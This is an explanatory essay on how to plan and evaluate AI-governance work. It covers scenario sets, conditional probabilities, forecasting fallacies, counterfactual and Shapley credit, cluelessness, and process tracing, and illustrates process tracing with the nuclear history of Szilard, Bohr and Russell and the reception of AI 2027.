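The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026) gives all British government departments a common set of futures for testing their own plans, rather than a list of recommended policies. Its five scenarios differ in AI's capability, who has access to it, security, adoption, the effect on jobs, and cooperation between countries. None includes a response by the British government, so a department can add its own policy and ask what would change.

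Suppose a ministry plans to retrain office workers who lose their jobs to AI. In the Slow Burn scenario, AI replaces workers only in certain sectors and roles, so a small programme might be enough. In Augmented Growth, the economy creates many new roles, and retraining could lead to jobs. In Transformation Economy, people are no longer involved in most tasks, so graduates may find no work. Much of the profit also goes abroad, so the government may struggle to tax the companies that gain. The ministry might keep the programme but prepare income support, and decide in advance how many unemployed graduates would trigger it. The Government Office for Science wants departments to use the scenarios in this way, for stress tests, contingency plans and early warnings.

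It gives no probabilities for the scenarios, so a department can find out where its policy fails but cannot calculate an average result. CFG's method goes further by recommending particular policies, but the selection depends on the evaluators' judgement. The comparison of strategic visions is instead about whether people with rival plans could support the same aim. None of the three methods measures how much difference a policy would make.

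### Futures missing from the set

CFG built its scenarios by reducing 25 factors to nine, such as whether AI can speed up AI research and whether one developer is well ahead. It treated each factor as true or false, which gives 512 combinations. It discarded the combinations it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into about ten types.

One discarded possibility was that powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, become available without large-scale misuse. CFG left it out because scenarios with misuse matter more for policy and because it wanted a manageable number of scenarios, not because it thought the possibility unlikely. That is reasonable for finding dangers, but it biases any later test of policies on open models. A ban would get credit for preventing misuse in the scenarios CFG kept, but it would never be tested in a future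 where it stopped people from using harmless models.

The British scenarios also have gaps. For the original set, the Government Office for Science identified 32 combinations of extreme outcomes and removed the implausible and incoherent ones, leaving 13. Experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative. In the 2026 set, the only scenario in which AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks also has weak international cooperation. An official would have to write another scenario to test preparations for something like Plan A, in which governments cooperate while AI reaches expert level.

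Covering every combination of factors soon becomes impossible. Convergence Analysis cites work in which Kilian and colleagues combined 14 factors and got 15,116,544 scenarios, which they reduced to four using a survey of experts and a computer method. But AI experts disagree widely, and their answers change with a question's wording, so the four scenarios may describe common opinions better than likely futures.

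Hua and Belfield avoided a similar problem by testing European competition law against one factor at a time instead of all 486 combinations. Testing factors separately can hide effects that appear only when they combine. For example, a planner might generally prefer AI to arrive slowly, but prefer it to arrive faster if making it safe turned out to be easy and the benefits were large. A precaution that takes less work than testing every combination is to take the policy that looks most robust, describe a future in which it would do serious harm, and check whether the set of futures contains anything similar.

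### When robust actions are weak

An action may suit every route because it does not address the hardest question. If the United States and China keep racing, better security stops thieves from copying their most dangerous models but does not stop either country from building a misaligned superintelligence. The low but steady scores for security in the invented table reflect this.

Some routes also need more than a small contribution. For example, a pact needs inspection methods that work by the time governments are ready to sign it. If every funder spreads its money evenly over all the routes, these methods may be finished too late, and a half-finished method will have been of little use. Some groups therefore have a reason to commit to one route, even if the field as a whole should cover several.

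CFG warns against choosing only a few of its twenty policies, because many of them depend on others. For example, the jointly governed AI laboratory it proposes could not train advanced models unless Europe also built the computing infrastructure. This dependence weakens the claim that the policies are robust. If all twenty were necessary and each independently had a 90% chance of adoption, the chance of adopting them all would be only about 12%. Fewer may be enough, but a policy that works in five AI futures can still fail because a parliament rejects another policy it depends on.

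Efforts on different routes may also cancel each other out, a problem that Maas describes in terms of strategic coherence. In the invented table, splitting the budget equally between export controls and inspection scores 3.5, 3 and 1.5. These scores are all positive, but they assume that neither action affects the other. If the export controls lead China to refuse inspectors, the work on inspection contributes nothing to the pact, and the combined score for that route falls from 1.5 to −3. Planners who score actions one at a time will miss this, and so will two organisations that each consider only their own work.

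### Early or later arrival

Planners also have to decide which arrival date to prepare for. Someone who expects advanced AI within two years needs plans that use existing techniques. Someone who expects it in twenty years can recruit students, or support a junior politician who may hold high office by then. People often argue that planners should concentrate on early arrival, because the world is less prepared for it and the risk of an AI takeover is higher.

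Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note by MacAskill and Mia Taylor, disputes this. They compare what an effort could achieve if AI research became fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, without considering how likely each date is. They call this "leverage". For work against AI takeover, leverage is the reduction in risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover. For work that improves the future in other ways, it is the improvement multiplied by the chance of avoiding a takeover.

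More time lets people accumulate money, skills and knowledge. Forethought reports that effective altruism, a movement that supplies many of the people and much of the money for AI safety, has historically grown 10–25% a year. At that rate it would be about two to six times as large after eight years. But governments and other funders would also have time to act, which might leave the movement with fewer good opportunities. It might also lose influence if leadership in AI passed from the companies its members know to a government project or to China.

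MacAskill and Taylor each estimated how good the future would be if humanity avoided an AI takeover. They multiplied the chances of avoiding extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, giving power to people with good enough values, and having those people reflect and bargain well. Taylor's results were 0.21 for 2027, 0.27 for 2035 and 0.14 for 2045, and MacAskill's were 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043. Taylor's inputs for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, which is still the lowest of Taylor's three results.

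Both rated 2035 best because an early arrival makes it more likely that a few people seize control, while a late one gives authoritarian governments more influence. The second claim depends on contestable guesses about China. Each put the chance of extreme concentration of power at about 50% if China gained a decisive advantage, compared with estimates of 7% to 22% if the United States did. A reader who trusts American institutions less would have a weaker reason to prefer 2035 to 2045.

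On these figures, work against takeover has more leverage in 2027 than in 2035 only if it reduces the risk by at least 29% more (Taylor) or 54% more (MacAskill). Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately could plausibly achieve this. It advises funders to focus on dates closer to 2035, because they would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars well so quickly. For people trying to improve the future in other ways, it tentatively recommends planning for about 2045. MacAskill and Taylor admit that they could easily have ranked early arrival first if they had used a slightly different model or done the same exercise on another day.

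The likelihood of each date can matter more than these differences. Suppose a researcher could reduce the risk of takeover by 1.5 percentage points if AI research became automated in 2027, and by 1 point if that happened in 2035. Early arrival has slightly more leverage on Taylor's figures and almost the same leverage on MacAskill's. If the researcher thinks 2035 is twice as likely as 2027, preparing for 2035 is the better choice on both sets of figures.

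Preparing for advanced AI to arrive early can also help if it arrives late, because researchers who train for an early arrival can keep working. The reverse is less often true, since a student who will finish a degree in 2030 cannot help in 2027. But some preparation for a late arrival has to begin now. Forethought gives the example of building a strong AI safety community in China, which would probably take many years and would matter most if China eventually took the lead in AI.

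## Estimating the chance of success and one's own share in it

After choosing a route, a planner still needs to estimate the chance that the whole route works and how much their own effort changes that chance. The two estimates can be very different. For example, a pact might be likely to succeed with or without a particular campaign. A campaign might also double the chance of a pact that will still almost certainly never happen.

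### The chance that every step works

For a route with the steps A, B and C,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B),

where P(B | A) is the probability of B given that A has happened. A longer route needs one more term for each step. In the case of Plan A, the planner should not ask how likely China is to accept a deal today. The right question is how likely China would be to accept in a world where an American president had already decided to offer one.

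Small differences in the probability of each step compound. A route with five steps has a 0.59 chance of success if each step has a probability of 0.9, but only 0.17 if each has a probability of 0.7. Few people could say whether the chance that a minister will cooperate is 0.7 or 0.9, so an honest estimate for a five-step route may have to range from 0.17 to 0.59.

The formula also helps show where work would do the most good. Raising a step's probability from 0.2 to 0.3 makes the whole route 50% more likely, while raising one from 0.8 to 0.9 makes it only 12.5% more likely.

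A second, independent route with a chance of 0.17 raises the total chance of success to 1 − 0.83 × 0.83, or 0.31. But routes to the same outcome usually depend on some of the same people. If each step has a chance of 0.7 and the routes share their first four steps, differing only in the fifth, the total is 0.22.

### Why detailed plans seem likelier

Adding an event to a story often makes the story feel more probable, although it can never make it so. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) told 142 students about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared deeply about social justice, and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Of the students, 85% chose the second answer, which cannot be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

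Perhaps the students took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who was not a feminist. The psychologists therefore asked another group to rate each statement separately on a scale, which gave them less reason to read the phrase that way, and 82% still rated the combination higher. Training in statistics helped, but 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses made the same error.

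Professional forecasters made a similar mistake about politics. At a conference in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group for the probability that this would happen and that Russia would also invade Poland. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. Since the groups were separate, no individual had contradicted themselves, and mentioning the invasion may have reminded the second group of a cause that the first had overlooked. The added detail would then have been useful, but at least one of the averages still had to be wrong.

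The error is more common when one detail could plausibly cause the other. In another experiment, 58% of students thought that a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the question combined one man's heart attack with a different man's age, 29% made the equivalent mistake.

Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome was feasible, but worked poorly as the main tool for estimating probabilities. They noted that a plan usually succeeds through one sequence of likely steps but can fail in many ways, each unlikely. Readers find the successful sequence much easier to picture.

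*Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay about these experiments, asks readers how many details their favourite futurist adds to each prediction. Counting details is only a rough check, since ten steps with a 0.99 chance each are more likely to all succeed than a single step with a 0.5 chance.

### Why long chains seem hopeless

People can also underestimate a plan's chance of success by dividing it into stages. They list many stages, give each a cautious probability, multiply the probabilities, and conclude that success is almost impossible. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk and human reasoning, calls this the "multiple-stage fallacy".

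Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* gives the example of the forecaster Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him at most a 50% chance at each, and so about 2% overall. By late March Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave Trump a 75% chance of the nomination.

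The markets' figure suggests that Silver had not imagined how strong a candidate Trump would have to be to get that far. But correcting those two stages alone would have raised the original estimate from 1.6% to only 4.7%. Arbital concedes that a low estimate in 2015 may have been reasonable.

According to *The multiple stage fallacy*, the main cause of the error is using absolute probabilities in the formula instead of conditional ones. Suppose there is a 0.5 chance that an AI disaster will frighten every government. If it does, each of five steps toward a treaty has a 0.8 chance of success, and otherwise each has a 0.2 chance. A planner who considers each step separately will give it a 0.5 chance and multiply the five chances to get 0.03. The correct answer is the average of 0.8⁵ and 0.2⁵, which is 0.16.

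People also avoid extreme probabilities. If ten steps each have a true chance of 97%, the route has a 74% chance of success, but a planner who never gives a step more than 90% will estimate at most 35%. Finally, some stages may be unnecessary. Silver's sixth stage was a fight at the party convention, but Trump won enough delegates beforehand to avoid one.

The formula is correct and the mistakes are in the numbers people put into it, so Yudkowsky goes too far in recommending never using the method. Without it, planners would have to rely on the kind of intuition that misled the forecasters in Istanbul. It makes more sense to use the method, estimate the outcome directly as well, and look for the reason if the two answers differ widely.

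Dependence between steps can also make a route less likely to succeed than multiplying their separate probabilities suggests. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that the features of Plan A that would attract China, such as access to algorithms and time to catch up, would make it unacceptable in Washington. Suppose each government would sign half of all possible deals. Multiplying gives a 25% chance that both would sign a deal picked at random, but if they favour opposite halves, the chance is zero. Friedman accepts that both governments might fear uncontrolled AI, but thinks this would not settle their dispute over who ends up ahead.

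*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* discusses the reverse of the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone who wants an outcome to look likely can list many alternative ways to reach it and slightly overestimate each one. Ten independent routes at 5% each give a 40% chance that at least one works, but if the true figure for each is 1%, the chance is 10%.

### The difference one campaign makes

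The counterfactual influence of an effort is

P(outcome | effort) − P(outcome | no effort).

Suppose a campaign raises the chance that governments adopt Plan A by one percentage point, and that adoption cuts the risk of catastrophe from 50% to 15%. The campaign then reduces the risk by 0.01 × 35, or 0.35 percentage points. The 15% is Kokotajlo's estimate of the risk if Plan A happens, but the 50% is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it.

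| Assumed risk without Plan A | Reduction if governments adopt it | Gain from the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 65 points | 0.65 points |
| 50% | 35 points | 0.35 points |
| 30% | 15 points | 0.15 points |
| 20% | 5 points | 0.05 points |

The risk without Plan A should cover everything governments might do instead, not only the worst alternative. Lifland's median estimate of the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI is 75% in an all-out race and 28% under Plan A, a difference of 47 points. Averaging his estimates for all the rival plans, weighted by the midpoints of the chances that he and his colleagues gave them, results in a risk of about 65% without Plan A. Adopting it would then reduce the risk by 37 points.

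Other forecasters would start from very different figures. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a group of experts concerned about AI put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while a sceptical group, mostly skilled general forecasters, put it at 0.12%. On the sceptics' figure, the same campaign could reduce the risk by at most 0.0012 percentage points, even if Plan A made AI perfectly safe.

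How a question is asked can matter even more. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers, cites an experiment in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Their estimates differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on the question format, and were much lower when the question included example odds of other unlikely events. A planner should therefore state the gain for several starting levels of risk.

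It is also easy to count the plan's possible collapse twice. Friedman reports that AI 2040 gives a roughly 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Multiplying the gain by the remaining 52% gives 0.18 points. This is correct only if Kokotajlo's 15% risk applies to worlds where the agreement holds, and a failed agreement returns the risk to exactly 50%. If the 15% already includes failed agreements, the multiplication counts them again, and the gain should stay at 0.35 points. If the 15% does not include them, and a collapse would restart the race with more computing power and raise the risk to 60%, the gain falls to 0.13 points.

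The estimate that the campaign raises the chance of adoption by one percentage point needs as much scrutiny as the risks. If the chance of adoption is 3%, the low end of the estimated range, one point is a third of the total. The estimate also has to account for what would have happened without the campaign. If another group would have hired the same staff and made the same case to the same officials, the campaign's influence may be close to zero, even if the officials think well of it.

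### Dividing the credit

Suppose engineers develop inspection devices while lobbyists win over politicians. Together they raise the chance of a pact by 10 percentage points, but neither group could raise it alone. Without the engineers, the gain would have been zero, so their counterfactual influence is 10 points, and the same is true of the lobbyists. Each group is right about its own influence, but adding the two gives 20 points, twice the actual gain, because both count the same 10 points.

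The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide such gains. A group's Shapley value is the average amount it adds when it joins, taken over every order in which the groups could join one at a time. The engineers add nothing if they join first and 10 if they join second, so their value is 5.

The Shapley values always add up to the actual gain, while counterfactual influences can add up to more or less than that. The table gives three versions of the example, with the engineers' figure listed before the lobbyists'.

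| Situation | Gain from each group alone | Gain from both | Counterfactual influence | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are necessary | 0 and 0 | 10 | 10 and 10 | 5 and 5 |
| Only the engineers can achieve something alone | 4 and 0 | 10 | 10 and 6 | 7 and 3 |
| Either is enough | 10 and 10 | 10 | 0 and 0 | 5 and 5 |

Which figure a donor should use depends on which decisions are still open. Suppose both groups are necessary, each costs $7 million, and the improvement in the pact's chances is worth $10 million to donors. If a different donor is considering each group, each may assume that the other group will go ahead anyway and expect a $10 million benefit for $7 million. Together they then spend $14 million on something worth $10 million. Shapley values credit each group with only $5 million, so both donors would refuse. But if the lobbyists have already done their work, funding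 the engineers brings the full $10 million benefit for $7 million, and a donor who relied on Shapley values would wrongly turn them down.

Credit is also a poor aim in itself. In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill, Mogensen and colleagues argue that, on some common definitions, wanting to make a difference is not the same as wanting the world to be better. For instance, a lobbyist who wants to make a difference would be disappointed to learn that the pact was going to pass anyway, even though this is good news for the world.

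### Breaking the question into conditional ones

Most people cannot say with confidence how likely a catastrophe is by 2100, but they may be able to say which earlier events would change their minds. In *Conditional Trees*, a study for the Forecasting Research Institute, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way to find such events. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of prediction. Each interviewee estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named earlier events that were reasonably likely and would significantly change that estimate.

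The researchers turned these events into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how they would change their forecast of extinction if it did or did not happen. The expected size of that change is the question's "value of information".

*CruxBench* (2026), which uses this idea to score AI models on the questions they write, also gives a rule that the answers must obey. Let q be the chance of the earlier event, p the present forecast, and p₁ and p₀ the forecasts if the event does or does not happen. Then

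p = q × p₁ + (1 − q) × p₀.

Suppose a planner gives a pact a 10% chance. An inspection trial has an even chance of success, and the planner would change the forecast to 14% if it succeeded and 6% if it failed, so the expected change is 4 points. A surprise summit on AI next month might raise the forecast to 60%, but if the summit has only a 2% chance of happening, the expected change is about 2 points. The planner should expect to learn more from the trial, even though the summit would have a much larger effect. The planner can also use the rule to find mistakes. If the forecast would rise to 14% after a successful trial but fall only to 9% after a failed one, it should already be 11.5%.

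McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with ten popular AI questions from forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 were more informative than all ten. For questions with answers due by 2030, theirs were nine times as informative on average. The advantage for later dates was about as large but not statistically significant.

Even so, the superforecasters expected the best question to resolve only about 6% of their uncertainty, compared with 0.3% for the best of the popular ones. The best question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffective, but a planner would want to know the answer long before such deaths occurred. The second best was about earlier harms, such as AI systems freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for more than a year. Superforecasters tended to learn most from concrete harms like these, while the experts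 put more weight on AI's capabilities and on whether developers had aligned it.

These results came from eight people making very quick judgements about unlikely events, and people may not change their minds in the way they predict. The researchers hope to check this as the questions resolve. *CruxBench* avoids part of the problem by using actual forecasts made just before and just after an event.

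*Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests an easier exercise, in which a person fills in their own probabilities for someone else's breakdown of a question. A sceptic of Plan A could do this with the steps in AI 2040. If the sceptic and the plan's authors disagree only about whether a president would propose the deal, they don't need to argue about inspection devices.

### When the effect might be negative

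So far the campaign for Plan A has always helped, at least a little. But persuading officials that superintelligence would decide the balance of power might also convince them to race to build it.

In *Cluelessness*, the philosopher Greaves distinguishes two kinds of doubt about the effects of an action. Helping an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds, which can change which children they conceive, and one of those children might become a dictator. But not helping her might have the same result, and we have no reason to think either more likely, so the possibilities cancel out in the expected value, even though one of them will happen. Greaves calls this "simple" cluelessness and thinks it harmless.

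The philosopher James Lenman objected that having no reason to favour one possibility over another does not justify giving them equal probabilities. A rule that assigns equal probabilities in such cases can produce contradictions. When a book is drawn from an unknown shelf, the chance that it is red is one half if the options are "red" and "not red", but much lower if every colour is a separate option. Greaves accepts that the unrestricted rule is false but argues that some restricted version must be right, because scientists rely on similar reasoning in medical trials.

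"Complex" cluelessness is more serious. It arises when there are reasons to think an action's wider effects are better than the alternative's, other reasons to think they are worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other. Greaves gives the example of a charity that hands out bednets against malaria. The nets save children's lives, which affects population size, and there are reasonable arguments both that a larger population is good and that it is bad. These arguments are not symmetrical, so they do not simply cancel out.

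Similarly, suppose the campaign will either raise or lower the chance of Plan A by one point, and its staff can only narrow the chance that it helps to between 40% and 70%. If Plan A reduces risk by 35 points, as before, the campaign's expected effect ranges from adding 0.07 points of risk to removing 0.14.

Greaves considers the reply that a rational person should settle on a single probability. At 55%, the campaign removes 0.035 points of risk and is worth running if it costs little. She allows that this reply may be correct, but also explores the possibility that a person should keep the whole range of probabilities. One rule would then permit any action unless some alternative is better at every probability in the range. This permits both running the campaign and cancelling it. A stricter rule permits an action only if no alternative is better at any probability in the range, which rules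 out both.

Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, argues that the permissive rule is plausible and conflicts with many of the priorities that effective altruists recommend. A donor who accepted the rule could not say that AI policy work was better than an ordinary charity if it came out better at some points in the range and worse at others.

In *Heuristics for clueless agents*, Thorstad and Mogensen (2020) respond by distinguishing a rational way of deciding from a rational choice. People who cannot work out which action is best may still decide rationally by using a simple rule. For everyday decisions, that rule might be to ignore distant effects. Longtermists cannot use that rule so easily, because distant effects are the reason they chose the work.

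When Muehlhauser looked for intermediate goals to fund in AI governance, experienced people could not agree on which would do more good than harm. This is a real example for a commenter on *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, who doubted that complex cluelessness mattered in practice and asked for one case, even an invented one, in which it would change a donation or a career.

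## Testing whether an effort made a difference

The claim that a campaign raises the chance of Plan A by one percentage point is a forecast. Once governments have decided, people can look for signs of the campaign's influence in how the decision came about. It helps to separate access, adoption and effect. An effort has access if the decision-maker reads the report or agrees to a meeting. It achieves adoption if the decision-maker then does some of what the report recommended, and it has an effect if the resulting measure changes the danger.

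Access to decision-makers is usually the easiest thing to prove, but it is weak evidence that an effort made a difference. A minister may meet an adviser out of politeness, or may adopt the adviser's proposed rule when the ministry had already drafted it.

### Process tracing

Political scientists use process tracing to test a causal claim about a single case that nobody can rerun. The investigator works out what traces the claimed cause should have left, then asks how likely each trace would be if the claim were true and if it were false.

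Take the invented institute that wanted a testing rule for AI models, and suppose the government has now adopted one. The claim is that the institute's report persuaded the minister, and the investigator starts by giving it a probability of 0.2. A search of the ministry's files then turns up a memo that quotes the report. The investigator thinks such a memo would have a 0.6 chance of existing if the report persuaded the minister. If it did not, the chance is 0.15, since an official might have added the quotation to support a decision already made. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the claim is now

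(0.2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.15) = 0.12 ÷ 0.24 = 0.5.

The memo is four times as likely if the claim is true, so finding it turns odds of 1 to 4 into even odds. If the investigator had searched the files and found no memo, the claim's probability would have fallen to 0.08 ÷ 0.76, or about 0.11.

In 1997 the political scientist Stephen Van Evera distinguished four kinds of test by how much passing supports a claim and how much failing weakens it. The table gives invented numbers for each, again starting from 0.2.

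| Test | Chance of the evidence if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Probability after finding it | Probability after looking and not finding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Hoop | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Smoking gun | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.88 | 0.15 |
| Doubly decisive | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.01 |

A true claim has to pass a hoop test. For example, if a report persuaded a minister, the minister's adviser must have received it before the ministry settled its plans. Passing adds little support for the claim, because many advisers receive reports that change nothing. Smoking-gun evidence, such as a note in which the minister cancels the old plan and cites the report as the reason, would be very surprising if the claim were false. Most ministers leave no such note even when a report persuades them, so failing to find one weakens the claim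 only slightly.

Doubly decisive evidence would settle the matter either way, but evaluators rarely have it, according to BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluation methods. The political scientist Mahoney writes that hoop and smoking-gun tests often become straw-in-the-wind tests, because the investigator is unsure how strictly the claim requires the evidence or how well the evidence rules out other explanations.

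Missing evidence counts more strongly against a claim when a search would probably have found it if the claim were true. TASO's *Process tracing briefing*, written for people who evaluate programmes in British universities, borrows the example of feeling for change in a pocket. Finding nothing is strong evidence that there is no change, because you would have felt any coins. Finding no trace of a report in a minister's published speeches is much weaker evidence that the report had no influence, since ministers seldom name their sources. TASO also warns against "just so" stories, in which an investigator explains away each awkward fact by adjusting the claim. The more the claim changes, the more new evidence it should need. An organisation can guard against this by writing down, before the decision, what evidence it expects to find.

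Investigators make two other mistakes that matter for AI policy. One is counting the same evidence twice. If a newspaper reports the ministry's memo and the investigator counts the article as independent evidence, the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.8 even though nothing new has been learned. The other is assuming that rival explanations exclude each other. An AI accident might also have frightened the minister, but that does not show that the report made no difference. Perhaps the minister looked for a plan because of the accident and found one in the report.

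### Necessary parts of a sufficient set

The accident and the report together are a common kind of cause. The philosopher Mackie (1965) discussed experts who say that a short circuit caused a house fire. The short circuit could not have burned the house down without flammable material nearby, and an overturned stove could have started a fire instead. But the short circuit was a necessary part of the set of conditions that was sufficient to burn the house down that day. Mackie called this kind of cause an "inus condition", short for an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition.

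John Mayne applied similar reasoning to public programmes. He developed contribution analysis while working at the Office of the Auditor General of Canada, according to the textbook chapter *Effect analysis and related approaches*. Where an experiment is impractical, *Contribution analysis* (Mayne, 2008) recommends checking the programme's theory of change, as Weiss did, and also considering other factors that could explain the result. If the theory holds up and the other factors do not account for the outcome, the evaluator has reasonable evidence that the programme contributed to it.

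Mayne (2012), in *Making causal claims*, argued that an intervention that is neither necessary nor sufficient by itself can still make a difference, provided it is a necessary part of a package of causes that were sufficient together. For the invented institute, the package might be the accident, the report, a minister with enough votes, and an adviser who had read the report and could explain it in time. The evaluator asks whether the other causes would have produced the same rule without the report.

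That question can be misleading, because a second sufficient package may have been present, such as one containing another institute's equally good proposal. In Mackie's example of the fire, the experts rule this out by finding that no other sufficient condition was present. Contribution analysis does not determine the size of a contribution. Mayne (2019), in *Assessing the Relative Importance of Causal Factors*, discusses ways to judge which causes mattered more, but thinks the question probably has no quantitative answer.

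### Szilard's patent, secrecy and letter

People who work on AI often look to the history of nuclear weapons for evidence that a few far-sighted people can reduce the danger of a new technology. The records are unusually good, and most of the decisions are old enough for historians to have traced them. Ord (2022) suggests using this history to identify possible dangers and strategies, but not as a detailed guide to AI, because the two cases are similar but not the same.

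The physicist Leo Szilard saw by 1934 that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible and might produce a bomb. Katja Grace wrote a case study of his efforts, and MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises her conclusions, noting that nobody had separately vetted them. Her conclusions differ a good deal from one effort to another.

Szilard's earliest step was to patent the chain reaction in secret, and the British authorities had accepted the patent by 1936, according to AI Impacts. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Grace asked a historian of nuclear secrecy about this choice, since a patent usually makes an invention more public. Szilard may have wanted to hide the idea, or to bring it to the military's attention. MIRI reports that the patent did neither. The claim that it alerted the military fails a hoop test. If the claim were true, Britain should have started serious work on a bomb in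 the late 1930s, but it did so only in 1940, after two other refugee physicists, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, had calculated that a bomb might need only a small amount of uranium.

Szilard had more success in 1939, after chemists in Berlin had split the uranium nucleus. He asked physicists in several countries to withhold results that would help Germany. In March he and Edward Teller discussed the matter with Enrico Fermi, who wanted to publish but gave way because the majority was against him. This is close to a smoking gun, since it would be odd for Fermi to hold back his own results if the other two had not argued for it.

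Within a day or two the three learned that Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris had published anyway. MIRI says that Joliot-Curie's decision largely ended the attempt at secrecy and that his publication caused several powers to start weapons programmes. The claim about weapons programmes may be slightly too strong, because other laboratories could make the same measurements, and his paper perhaps only brought the programmes forward. Either way, Szilard's plan needed every leading group to agree, and one refusal largely defeated it.

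Some results did stay secret. In 1940 Szilard persuaded Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that pure graphite could serve in a reactor. German physicists tested less pure graphite, got a discouraging result, and turned to heavy water, which was scarce. Grace concluded that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but may not have made much difference, because the project fell far behind the American one for unrelated reasons. Szilard's effort therefore achieved access, adoption and perhaps a real delay, but may have had little effect on the outcome he feared.

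Szilard's best-known effort is the letter of 2 August 1939, signed by Albert Einstein, which warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build a bomb. Physics World's *Leo Szilard* gives the usual account, that the letter "eventually led to the creation of the Manhattan Project". Grace found that the letter prompted Roosevelt to set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium, but that the committee does not appear to have caused the later acceleration of the American programme.

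The dates support Grace. The committee's first grant was $6,000, and two years passed before Roosevelt approved a large effort in October 1941. By then a British committee, building on the work of Frisch and Peierls, had concluded that a bomb was feasible and sent its findings to Washington. The British work did not depend on Einstein's letter, so it could have been part of a second sufficient package. The letter may still have contributed something, because the small grant helped Fermi and Szilard buy graphite for their experiments, but the record doesn't support a link nearly as strong as "eventually led to" suggests.

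### Bohr's meetings and Russell's proposal

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had better access to heads of government than almost any other outside expert. He escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and joined the Allied bomb project. He thought the United States and Britain should tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, because surprise would make a post-war arms race more likely. The Supreme Court justice Felix Frankfurter carried his ideas to Roosevelt. Bohr met Churchill in May 1944, and the meeting went badly. In August he spoke with Roosevelt for more than an hour and came away encouraged.

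In September the two leaders met at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park and signed a short memorandum. It rejected the idea of telling the world about the bomb to seek an international agreement, and called for inquiries to make sure that Bohr leaked nothing to the Russians. This comes close to doubly decisive evidence, because the two people Bohr most needed to persuade put their decision against him in writing within weeks of his encouraging talk with one of them. Szilard also came under suspicion. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted to imprison him as a security risk, but Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, prevented it.

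Bohr may have had some influence by another route. At Los Alamos he had discussed international control with Robert Oppenheimer, who later did much to shape the American government's Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946. The report proposed an international authority to own dangerous nuclear materials and facilities. It became the basis of the Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations that June and the Soviet Union rejected. If Bohr contributed, the government adopted his ideas in an altered form, though this did not prevent the arms race. The evidence that he contributed is only moderate. Szilard had also pressed the government for international control before the first test of the bomb, so the idea had several sources.

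Bertrand Russell's proposal of autumn 1945 shows how a resemblance between a proposal and a later plan can mislead. He wanted the United States to use its short-lived monopoly on atomic weapons to create a confederation that would control them. The Soviet Union could join, and Russell was prepared to threaten it with war if it refused. About eight months later, the Baruch Plan also offered international control under American leadership.

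The threat was the distinctive part of Russell's proposal, so an investigator should look for a similar threat in American policy. But the United States never gave the Soviet Union an ultimatum, and the American nuclear monopoly ended with the Soviet test of August 1949. Russell had a public platform, including a speech in the House of Lords in November 1945, but no known access to the people who wrote the Baruch Plan. The features his proposal shares with the plan have a well-documented source, the Acheson–Lilienthal report. Crediting Russell with them would therefore require new evidence, such as a draft or letter that mentions him, written by someone who worked on the report.

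### AI 2027 and the vice president

The AI Futures Project published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, and it reached millions of readers. About seven weeks later, the columnist Douthat (2025) published *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*, an interview with the American vice president. Vance mentioned that he had read the paper by "the guy that you had on", meaning Daniel Kokotajlo, an earlier guest. Few think-tank reports have such direct evidence that a senior official read them.

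Douthat then asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance answered, "I don't know. That's a good question." He also worried that China might not pause even if the United States did.

*se gyges response to ai 2027*, a critique of the scenario, argues that readers broadly took *AI 2027* as a warning about competition with China, not about unsafe AI, and gives Vance's answer as one example. A forum reader replied that American officials had seen new technologies as a contest with China for more than a decade, so Vance could have had this worry without *AI 2027*. It seemed new to this reader that Vance did not immediately dismiss a pause.

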